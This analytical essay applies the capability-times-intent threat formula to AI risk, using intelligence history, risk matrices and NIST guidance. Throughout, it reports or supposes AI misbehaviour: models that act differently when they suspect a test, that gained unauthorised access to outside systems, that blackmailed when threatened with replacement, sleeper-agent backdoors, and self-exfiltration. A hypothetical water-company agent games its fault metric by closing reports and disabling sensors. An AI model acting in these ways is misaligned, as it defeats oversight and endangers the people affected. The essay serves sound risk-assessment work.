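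The choice of denominator can also make a rate misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber-security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth case, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four and no others as serious, a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

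The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models' behavior had not improved. Most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model in them had no obvious opportunity to attack anyone. An estimate of propensity needs to divide the number of times a system acted by the number of times it could have acted.

### When the model suspects a test

All these figures depend on the assumption that a model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere, which is getting harder to defend. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the Institute's findings of 2 December. OpenAI has also noticed that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect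 safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may behave no differently. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure directly how this belief affects behaviour in Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and in some runs added a line at the start stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

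The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. It is still the right kind of experiment because it changes only the information the model has about being tested. It also suggests that a model can go from not responding to that information to acting on it within a single version.

The possible size of the error is easy to work out. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a the rate at which it misbehaves in those runs, and b the rate in the others. Then

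measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and misbehaves in 1 percent of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, then b, the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test, is also 1 percent. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining 4 percent of runs, and b is 25 percent. The test result is compatible with both values.

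The 25 percent figure is a forecast for real use only if the model never suspects that real use is a test. A model that always suspected a test would always behave well, at least until it learned to tell tests from real use. Testers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test both during testing and in real use, and they usually have better figures for one than for the other.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The people in the original incident were real, so a mistaken belief in a test did not protect them.

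Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because such behaviour shows that the model will behave badly in at least some circumstances it can convince itself it is in. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, since it may show only that the model recognised the test.

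### Translating a network's activity into text

Testers used to find out what a model suspected by reading what it wrote. But a model may not write down its suspicion that it is being tested, so researchers have built tools that translate some of its internal activity into readable text.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic used such tools on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the readouts reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 1 meant that the readouts contained no trace of it, and 6 or more meant that they connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

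This can catch a suspicion that the model left out of its answer and link it to a particular decision, which a written transcript alone can't do. For an intelligence analyst, the nearest equivalent is an intercepted cable, which also reveals something the other side left out of its public statements. But a readout is itself an interpretation and may be wrong, whereas someone at least wrote the cable in a language.

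The readouts would also lower the result of the earlier calculation if the two awareness figures measured the same thing. If awareness shaped the model's choice in 43 percent of runs rather than 96, and always prevented misbehaviour in those runs, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1 percent would imply a rate of about 1.8 percent in the other runs instead of 25. But the figures come from different tests with different definitions, and being more reassuring is not a reason to prefer the lower one.

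cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reported how often awareness affected a choice and gave little or no estimate of which way, or by how much. Readouts alone cannot settle that. An experimenter has to change the awareness and watch the behaviour, as Anthropic did when it suppressed the relevant activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model misbehaved more. Even then the result is a better-informed rate for the situations tested. It isn't a goal read off the network, and it leaves the step from tests to real use where it was.

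### Multiplying words

Many official judgements about AI risk are expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the cyber-security incidents. Mowshowitz's commentary on the next release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls such category judgements "a function of vibes" but agrees that most of the resulting decisions are good.

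A scale like very low, low, medium and high is ordinal, which means it puts the levels in order but doesn't specify the distances between them. "Low" is more than "very low", but it could be twice as much or a hundred times as much. People often number the levels anyway, which makes it tempting to multiply them.

Suppose an agency rates one system as high in capability and low in propensity, and another as medium in both. If low, medium and high are scored 1, 2 and 3, the first system scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the second 2 × 2 = 4, so the second ranks as the greater threat. If the levels are scored 1, 2 and 5 instead, their order is the same, but the first system scores 5 and the second still scores 4. The ranking reverses although neither system has changed, because the product of ordinal scores depends on numbers chosen for convenience.

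Real probabilities don't have this defect. If an agent tries to delete the backups in 5 percent of migrations, and 40 percent of its attempts succeed, it deletes them in 2 percent of migrations. The multiplication is exact as long as the 40 percent is the success rate on the occasions when the agent actually tries.

Capability tests usually measure how often an agent succeeds when ordered to act, rather than when it chooses to act. Suppose testers order an agent to delete the backups on every server, and it succeeds on the 10 percent that are badly protected. Multiplying that 10 percent by the agent's 5 percent propensity to try gives a loss on 0.5 percent of servers. But if the agent notices which servers are badly protected and tries only on those, every attempt succeeds and the loss is 5 percent, ten times as much. The separate scores are therefore misleading when an agent is good at judging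 its chances of success, and judging them is itself a capability.

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made objections of both kinds in 2008. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* examined the coloured grids that organisations use to rate the likelihood and severity of dangers. Cox showed that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of dangers, and can rate the smaller of two risks as the larger. If more frequent dangers tend to be less severe, a grid can do worse than choosing at random.

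In the second article, Cox examined the formula that American officials used to set counterterrorism priorities, which multiplies threat by two other factors. The formula does not adjust for correlations between its factors, and its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. Cox also objected to giving an intelligent attacker a fixed probability of attacking, since the attacker will look at the defences and change the plan. Cox preferred to model how an attacker would respond to each possible defence.

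Supporters of scoring can answer that officials need to set priorities quickly, and that a crude score is easier to challenge than an unexplained hunch. This is a fair reason to write the ratings down, but it does little to justify multiplying them. Cox's alternative is also easier to apply to AI than to terrorists, because testers can test the agent against each defence and observe what it does. Siren does a little of this when it compares the same models with and without a clear statement of the rules.

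### When capability and intent rise together

Suppose an analyst has good numbers for capability and intent but is unsure of both, as analysts always are. The natural shortcut is to take the best estimate of each and multiply. This gives the right average only if the two are uncorrelated. In general, for capability C and intent I,

E[CI] = E[C]E[I] + Cov(C,I).

E is the average over possible cases, weighted by how likely each is. Cov, the covariance, is positive if cases with high capability tend to have high intent, and negative if they tend to have low intent.

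Suppose training is equally likely to have produced a weak system that mostly does as it is told or a strong system that pursues results by whatever means work.

| Case | Capability | Intent | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and compliant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Strong and determined | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Multiplying the average capability by the average intent gives 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.1925, but the true average threat is 0.28. The difference, 0.0875, is the covariance between capability and intent. The shortcut understates the threat by nearly a third because it assumes a system with middling capability and middling intent, which matches neither case.

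If we swap the intents, so that the weak system has 0.6 and the strong one 0.1, the averages stay the same and the shortcut still gives 0.1925. The true figure is now 0.105, so the shortcut overstates the threat by more than 80 percent. An analyst therefore needs to know whether intent rises or falls with capability, and for AI there are reasons to expect either.

One reason to expect intent to rise with capability is that a more capable system has more intermediate goals worth pursuing. An agent that cannot escape its sandbox gains nothing by trying. O'Rahilly and Kaviani observe that more capable models are better at escaping and can take more serious actions once outside, so they have more to gain from the same opportunity.

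A reason to expect the opposite is that the company that makes a model more capable may also train it better. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests of cyber-security skill, and misused what it found outside the sandbox half as often. Mythos 5.2 is more skilled still. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searching for vulnerabilities, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mythos 5.2's rate of misaligned use was at most 1.6 percent, down from 12.7 percent.

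Taking these figures at face value, capability doubled and propensity fell to about an eighth, so their product fell to about a quarter. (Finding bugs is only one kind of capability, and twice as many bugs need not mean twice the damage.)

But capability can also hide propensity. A more capable model is better at recognising a test, and may be better at avoiding whatever the testers look for. Its measured propensity then falls while its real propensity stays the same. If that explained all the improvement since Mythos 5.1, the product would have doubled instead of falling to a quarter. Which conclusion is right depends on how far the tests can be trusted. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the incident, but disagreed over whether newer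 models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the test.

Both explanations probably contribute. Improved training is the likelier reason for the fall from 25.8 to 12.7 percent, because the two models involved recognised tests about as readily as other models of the time, judging by how little peralice's extra line affected Fable 5.1. The later fall is harder to explain because it coincided with a jump in how much such a line affected behaviour. Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models did better on Siren. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that awareness of tests may be more widespread than the company believes. If either is true, a correlation measured on last year's models will not reliably predict how next year's behave.

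### One in 100,000, a million times

A very low propensity sounds like something an analyst could round down to zero. Suppose a system takes a harmful action in 1 run out of 100,000, and its users run it a million times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995 percent.

If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of acting harmfully in each run, a million runs will produce about ten harmful actions on average. A million runs is not many for a popular model, so some harm is nearly certain even if an analyst rounded the model's intent to zero and any particular run is almost certainly safe. People who work on counterterrorism don't have this problem, because a group with a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking doesn't get a million chances in a month.

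To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure, whereas Siren has a little over 1,700 scenarios.

The word "independent" matters here because copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, and so can share a flaw. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the model never takes the harmful action, and a 1 percent chance that it has a flaw that makes it do so in 1 run out of 1,000. The average rate is again 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of harmful actions in a million runs is again ten. But the chance of at least one is now about 1 percent instead of nearly 100 percent. If the model does have the flaw, the expected number is about a thousand.

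This changes how an agency should respond to a first failure. If the runs are independent, one harmful action in a million is slightly good news, because the analyst expected ten, and the agency can sensibly carry on. If the weights carry a shared flaw, one harmful action is very bad news, because the agency now knows the flaw exists and that perhaps a thousand more harmful actions will follow, so it should stop every copy.

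Real models fall somewhere in between. The four incidents Anthropic found in its 481 million transcripts lean towards a shared cause, though the cause wasn't only in the weights. All four came from tests built by one outside partner, in which the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An investigator who knew about the faulty connection could have said where to look. Averaging the incidents over all 481 million transcripts would hide this by suggesting that they could happen anywhere at any time.

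Models with different product names may not be independent either. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but a company that used one to check the other would get a much less independent check than it might expect from the two names.

### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes a thought experiment in which a national security adviser has to estimate a new country's intent and multiply it by its capability (Amodei, 2026). The country appears somewhere in the world in about 2027 and stands for a large number of AI systems in a data centre. Each of its 50 million people is far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and their motives could be anything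 from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien".

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei thinks it should be clear that the situation is dangerous. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a stronger phrase from Amodei's essay, "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

Multiplying intent by capability is easier here than estimating intent. Amodei has fixed the country's capability at an extremely high level. Because capability doesn't vary, it can't covary with intent, so the adviser can multiply average intent by capability without the error in the table. The result then depends almost entirely on intent, for which the exercise gives only a very wide range.

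An average is a bad summary of that range. Suppose the adviser puts the country's capability at 1, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its intent is 0 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.9. The average threat is 0.09, the same score as for an equally capable country whose intent is known to be 0.09. The score doesn't show that the two countries call for different responses. The adviser could reasonably tolerate the second country and guard against occasional trouble, but urgently needs to find out whether the first country's intent is 0 or 0.9.

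Estimating the AIs' intent would be partly easier than estimating a real country's if the adviser's own state housed the data centre, because the state's testers could repeat their questions as often as they liked. But AIs more capable than any Nobel Prize winner could presumably tell when they were being tested, so the estimate would be least reliable when their capability made a mistake most dangerous.

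The 50 million also would not differ from one another as citizens do. If most of them are copies of one model, they may all share an unwanted goal, and ten thousand interviews would be closer to ten thousand variations of one interview. On the other hand, copies working for thousands of different customers might have no common project, in which case "country" is the wrong word. Amodei concedes that the analogy isn't perfect. It is most misleading here, because calling the systems a country assumes that they act as one, which is what the adviser ought to be checking.

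Amodei judges the country dangerous before anyone has established what it wants. The threat formula supports that judgment only if the adviser has some reason to put intent above zero. Ignorance can be that reason, as it was for Austria after the Napoleonic Wars, which could not safely wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. The same reasoning does not make France a threat to Britain, because British analysts have many decades of evidence about France, while the adviser has none about the new country.

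The adviser also has an option that a real country's neighbours lack, because people decide how many of the AI systems to run and what each can access. People will probably give the most access to the systems with the best test results. This lowers the danger if the tests are sound, since the worst systems then get the least opportunity to do harm. But if the systems that score best are also the best at recognising tests, the same policy gives the most opportunity to the systems whose intent the adviser knows least about.

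## What does the formula leave out?

In February 1962, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee pointed to the danger of a nuclear war that neither side wanted. An analyst relying on the threat formula would have missed this danger even with perfect figures for capability and intent. The committee's officials routinely assessed Soviet capabilities and intentions, so people who thought in the formula's terms already knew it was incomplete.

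### What "accidental war" meant

In *The Likelihood of War with the Soviet Union up to 1966* (1962), the committee was most concerned about a nuclear war that grew out of miscalculation, though it had also considered accidental launches. One side might wrongly believe that the other would back down, misjudge what the other would tolerate, or fail to foresee where an ally's policies would lead. In all these cases, the governments are pursuing other aims and do not intend a nuclear war.

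Politicians found these possibilities hard to distinguish. According to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament, Philip Noel-Baker MP reminded the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, on 28 February 1963 that a week earlier he had endorsed the view that the risk of accidental war was infinitesimal. Macmillan explained that he had meant a weapon set off by an officer's mistake or moment of madness, which strict procedures guarded against. He agreed that "accidental war" could also mean a war that arose from tension and bluff without the governments really wanting it, and thought that 1914 almost fitted that description. When Noel-Baker raised the chain of command, Macmillan allowed that an officer giving an order without authority might be a third category.

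So when Macmillan called the risk infinitesimal, he was thinking only of accidents like a faulty switch or a mad officer. His own intelligence committee was most worried about two governments misreading each other, which better locks do nothing to prevent.

Another MP, Tom Driberg, asked how a nuclear war could happen, by accident or otherwise, if there were no nuclear weapons. Macmillan wanted time to study the question. It was a good question because an accidental war still requires capability, even though it requires no intent.

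Four months earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had launched a missile without a political decision to do so. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts that an Atlas intercontinental missile took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California at 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962. Officials had approved the test flight in advance, and the missile carried a test re-entry vehicle. President Kennedy and his advisers were concentrating on Cuba and didn't know about the launch. Nobody meant it as a threat, but a Soviet officer who learned of it that morning might have thought it was one.

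### The target, the opening and the damage

The threat formula has no term for the vulnerability of the threatened party, so reducing that vulnerability doesn't change the score. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. The Federation of American Scientists classes hotlines as a way to reduce vulnerability, in this case vulnerability to misperception. But the hotline removed no missiles and changed neither government's aims, so the score would be the same before and after.

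The formula also has no term for opportunity, although detectives have long looked for means, motive and opportunity. (Vandepeer points out that they mostly do this to find a suspect after a crime, whereas a threat analyst has to look ahead.) The 2002 Bali bombings show why opportunity matters. Jemaah Islamiyah would have found it much harder to kill 88 Australians in Australia, but tourists had travelled to a place within its reach, which gave the bombers an opportunity without changing their skill or hatred.

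For an AI system, opportunity mostly means access. Organisations limit what their systems can read and do, but CNAS expects growing pressure to relax those limits, because a model that analyses intelligence well is more useful when it has access to more of it. Capability and opportunity will therefore tend to rise together, whatever the system's goals.

The formula also leaves out the size of the consequences. NotPetya, malware that hit Ukraine in 2017, spread automatically between networks and disrupted organisations far from its original target, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. An analyst in Copenhagen could reasonably have put the attackers' intent towards Danish shipping close to zero.

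The formula also leaves out how hard a harm is to undo. Two systems with the same skill and propensity to break rules can differ greatly in danger if their owners can reverse only one system's actions. CNAS singles out self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there, because its operators then lose most of their power to change it or switch it off.

### Changing the actor

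Multiplying capability by intent gives a score for the actor's current state. But the owner of an AI system can retrain it, and the formula doesn't predict how retraining will affect the score.

Retraining can backfire. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors sometimes catch a model reasoning about how to deceive its user. If a government refuses to buy any model whose reasoning contains such passages, developers have an incentive to train their models not to write them. CNAS warns that this can hide the problem without removing it. The buyer would then lower its estimate of the model's intent even though the intent had not changed.

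Models that learn to exploit loopholes in their scoring can go on to misbehave in unrelated tasks. When researchers told a model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, it did not pick up the wider misbehaviour. But an owner cannot always correct a model. Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agent" models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

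### A water company's agent

The main amendments to the formula are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a British water company uses a British-trained AI agent to deal with equipment faults across its network. In training, the developers scored the agent on how few fault reports stayed open, and it learned to keep the number low whether or not anyone fixed the faults. It now closes some reports without a repair. When engineers take away its permission to close reports, it makes the sensors less sensitive so that fewer reports appear.

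A broken chlorine pump could go unnoticed for days, even though nobody wants unsafe water and no foreign service has accessed the system. An analyst who takes intent to mean ill will would score the agent at zero under the threat formula. An analyst who looks for a plan would find one to keep the count down, with unsafe water only as a side effect.

### Multiplying in the target and the damage

The commonest repair in American national security work is to multiply threat by vulnerability and consequence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance in a given year that the agent will hide a failed chlorine pump, and a 10 percent chance that nobody else would then notice in time. If 50,000 customers depend on the pump, the expected number who drink unsafe water is

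0.2 × 0.1 × 50,000 = 1,000 a year.

If a technician starts testing the water by hand every day, and this cuts the chance of nobody noticing to 1 percent, the expected number falls to 100. The company has cut the risk by 90 percent without learning anything about the agent's goals. The Federation of American Scientists says vulnerability is often the easiest factor for defenders to influence, because it results largely from their own choices.

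But the 20 percent is a forecast of behaviour. If the company had scored intent as ill will instead, the calculated risk would be zero for any number of customers.

There is also some doubt about whether the agent belongs under threat or vulnerability. The Federation thinks the line between the two may blur for advanced AI, because weak oversight would allow a system to become a threat. An analyst can then count one fact twice, which makes the danger look smaller when the scores are below 1. Suppose half of the company's sensors are unprotected, so the agent can reach them. The analyst might score the agent's capability at 0.5 and the company's vulnerability at 0.5, both for that reason. The product is 0.25, although the agent can silence the sensors on half of the pumps.

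### Two kinds of threat source

NIST, the American standards agency, avoids the zero in a different way. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for federal computer systems outside national security, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, so storms count as well as spies.

NIST sorts the sources of such threats into hostile attacks, human errors, failures of the organisation's own equipment and software, and disasters or failures beyond its control. Analysts rate adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, which is how specifically they aim at the organisation. They rate other sources by the range of their effects, and use historical evidence and other data to estimate how likely those effects are. Intent therefore affects the score only after an analyst has decided that the source is an adversary.

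The water company's agent looks like a case of the company's own software failing. An analyst would then look up how often such failures have happened before, but a model that the developer updated last month has almost no history. Test results could partly make up for the missing history.

Classing the agent as a software failure has another drawback. NIST describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by waiting, picking another target, adding resources or changing their method. The agent changed its method when it moved from closing reports to turning down sensors. But NIST describes threat shifting only for adversaries, so an analyst who had classed the agent as a software failure would have no prompt to ask what it might try next.

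Under NIST's definition, the analyst could not call the agent an adversary instead. An adversary must be an individual, group, organisation or government that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Harmful conduct is enough, even without intent, but the agent is software, so it fails the definition whether or not it has intent.

This is easy to fix. NIST offers its list of sources as an example, lets organisations define their own, and doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the ratings. It also notes that one event can have many sources. A server may go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The water company could start with the event "chlorine alarm disabled" and list the agent as a possible cause, without first deciding what kind of thing the agent is.

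### Looking beyond the actor

Vandepeer would keep capability and intent when analysts can identify the actor, but would also have them study what is under threat, the surrounding environment and the actor's situation.

The vulnerability approach starts from what someone could harm. According to Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher whom Vandepeer cites, American analysts turned to it after September 2001 because they found terrorists' intentions and capabilities hard to assess. Jenkins also showed the approach's weakness by listing possible targets, from airports and shopping malls to reservoirs and waterworks, which are too many for any country to guard. A single water company has far fewer targets and knows that its chlorine supply is among the most important. It could protect the supply against burglars, floods and the agent, but might never discover that the agent was closing reports.

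Under the environmental approach, analysts ask what conditions allow threats to develop, even before they know who is behind them. Australian officials thought that Singapore's strict security had made it a dangerous place for Jemaah Islamiyah to operate. Stewart Patrick, who studied the supposed link between failed states and terrorism, found that international terrorists generally preferred weak but functioning states to collapsed ones, because they need banks, transport and telephones. The water company's agent similarly needs a working network that nobody watches closely. A regulator could require tamper-proof records at every utility before any agent had misbehaved, but it couldn't learn from general trends which company has a problem this month.

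The situational approach draws on the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, who argued that people attribute too much of others' behaviour to character and too little to circumstances. Zimbardo's best-known evidence, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is weak because the researchers coached the guards. The evidence for AI systems is better because testers can change one circumstance at a time. In Anthropic's experiments, for example, the blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals.

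At the water company, the circumstance that matters is the count of open reports. If managers based human engineers' bonuses on that count, the engineers would probably close reports early too. But the managers could change the engineers' behaviour by changing the bonuses, whereas the agent learned its goal in training and may keep pursuing it after the company stops counting.

Vandepeer also cites Cynthia Kurtz and David Snowden, who doubted that states always act deliberately. They suggested that analysts ask "What does it mean that this happened?" instead of asking what anyone had in mind. The firm Stratfor similarly accused the CIA of studying Mikhail Gorbachev's intentions when the Soviet collapse was beyond his control. These warnings are useful, but someone at the water company will eventually have to look at what the agent is trying to do. Otherwise, the engineers will keep blocking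 one route at a time.

### Accidents that careful people have

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before operators can work out what is wrong. Such accidents can happen without malice, and often without negligence. On this view, the agent is one part among many, and the company should loosen the connections between the parts. For instance, it could put the chlorine alarms on a separate network or decide not to use an agent there.

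Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini were among the researchers who gave a more hopeful answer, after studying organisations that ran hazardous operations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few accidents. The researchers credited habits such as paying close attention to small failures, assigning clear responsibility, and letting the people nearest a problem stop the work. A water company that adopted these habits would investigate every near miss and allow any technician to switch the agent off.

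The Federation of American Scientists considers the two theories complementary, but sees obstacles to achieving high reliability with AI. The successful organisations were tightly run, whereas several companies may share control of one AI system. Operators may also grow complacent as the AI becomes more reliable. The water company has a further problem, because its staff would depend on early signs of trouble that the agent has learned to suppress.

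Neither theory was designed for a component that can keep trying after it fails. Safety engineers often picture defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Suppose there are four independent layers of defence, and each stops nine faults out of ten. A random fault gets through all four once in 10,000 times. Suppose instead that an agent can make ten independent attempts at each layer without anyone noticing, with a one-in-ten chance of success each time. Its chance of passing one layer is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, and its chance of passing all four is about 18 percent, roughly 1,800 times that of a random fault.

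The table sets out how each approach would handle the agent.

| Approach | Where it puts the agent | Role of intent | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat × vulnerability × consequence | A threat, or a gap in oversight | Part of the threat score | Test rates, weak points, people affected | Reduce whichever factor is easiest |
| NIST | Software failure | Adversaries only | Past incidents, test data | Repair and monitor the software |
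| Vulnerability | One danger to the water among many | None | What would harm customers | Protect the chlorine supply |
| Environment | A product of lax conditions | None at first | Trends across utilities | Rules on records and access |
| Situation | A system shaped by its circumstances | Something circumstances produce | Behaviour as conditions change | Change the task and the training |
| Normal accidents | A part of a tightly coupled system | None | How failures could combine | Separate the parts, or leave the agent out |
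| High reliability | A hazard for staff to manage | None | Near misses and early signs | Drills, reporting, power to stop |

### Neither adversary nor accident

Dividing dangers into adversaries and accidents conflates how a danger arose with how it responds to defences. Most familiar dangers fall into the same category on both counts. A burglar means to break in and will try the window if the door is locked, while a flood has no aims and won't look for a gap in the wall. The danger from the water company's agent arose from a badly chosen scoring rule, as an accident might, but the agent reacts to safeguards more like a burglar.

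| | Does not adapt to defences | Adapts to defences |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants the harm | Buried landmine | Burglar |
| Nobody wants the harm | Flood | Drug-resistant bacteria, the water company's agent |

Bacteria can adapt to a countermeasure without any intent. A drug that worked for years can stop working because resistant strains survive and spread. Doctors manage this without considering intent, by combining drugs, using them sparingly and continuing to test for resistance. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since bacteria adapt by chance over generations, while an AI agent may work out another route in an afternoon.

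The Federation of American Scientists similarly treats misaligned agents separately from accidents and attackers. Not every system with a wrong goal belongs in the new category. The software agent that ran past its coin was pursuing the wrong goal, but it did nothing to defeat its trainers. Engineers can test whether a system belongs there, without agreeing on whether it intends anything, by blocking a route in simulation and watching whether it finds another. If the water company's agent finds another route in 40 runs out of 100, they know that closing routes one by one will not be enough.

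### Too little intent or too much

Suppose the company's security team looks for an attacker, finds none and hands the problem to maintenance. The maintenance team resets the sensors, as it would after any fault, and closes the case. Nobody is then watching for the agent's next move. Requiring intent before taking a danger seriously risks this kind of oversight, which matters most when the harm is severe and hard to reverse.

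Overestimating intent can also do harm. If alarms fail at six waterworks during a confrontation with Russia because all six companies bought the same AI agent, ministers may wrongly suspect sabotage. This would be the kind of misjudgement in a tense moment that the Joint Intelligence Committee feared in 1962.

Even if everyone correctly identifies the agent as the cause, calling it hostile encourages people to treat it as an enemy and contain it with locks, isolation and surprise inspections. Some of that would help, but it can draw attention away from why the developer scored the agent on open reports and why the company let one system control both the repairs and the alarms. Those decisions caused the problem, and the people who made them are easier to change by persuasion than a trained network is.

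Inside the company, it is probably safer to treat the agent too much like an adversary than too little. The company might pay for water tests and a separate alarm network that it didn't strictly need, but the opposite mistake could make customers ill. Between nuclear powers, a false accusation could be far worse than a late diagnosis. The precautions don't have to wait for a verdict on intent in either case. Engineers can separate the networks and test for workarounds while investigators examine the scoring rule.

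### Where the formula still works

The formula is still useful for assessing people who misuse AI. Suppose a million people use a model that can find security flaws in software, and 100 of them want to break into other people's computers. The model gives all of them much the same capability, so intent is what distinguishes the 100 from programmers fixing their own code. Bill Flynt, a military writer whom Vandepeer cites, made a similar argument in 2000 about the spread of military technology, concluding that analysts should concentrate on intent when capabilities are widely available.

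Multiplication also gives sensible results here. If a new version of the model doubles everyone's capability from 0.3 to 0.6, the threat from each of the 100 doubles, while the threat from each of the other 999,900 stays at zero. The zeros are reasonable because most users don't want to attack anyone, and the police have familiar ways to investigate those who do. The police can also deter people, since a hacker may fear prison.

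Analysts would still need to consider weak targets and the scale of the damage, and some cases will need both the threat formula and tests of the AI agent. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to copy a firm's customer list, and the agent also wipes the firm's backups, which the criminal never asked for and gains nothing from. The threat formula covers the theft, but someone has to test the agent to prevent another loss of backups.
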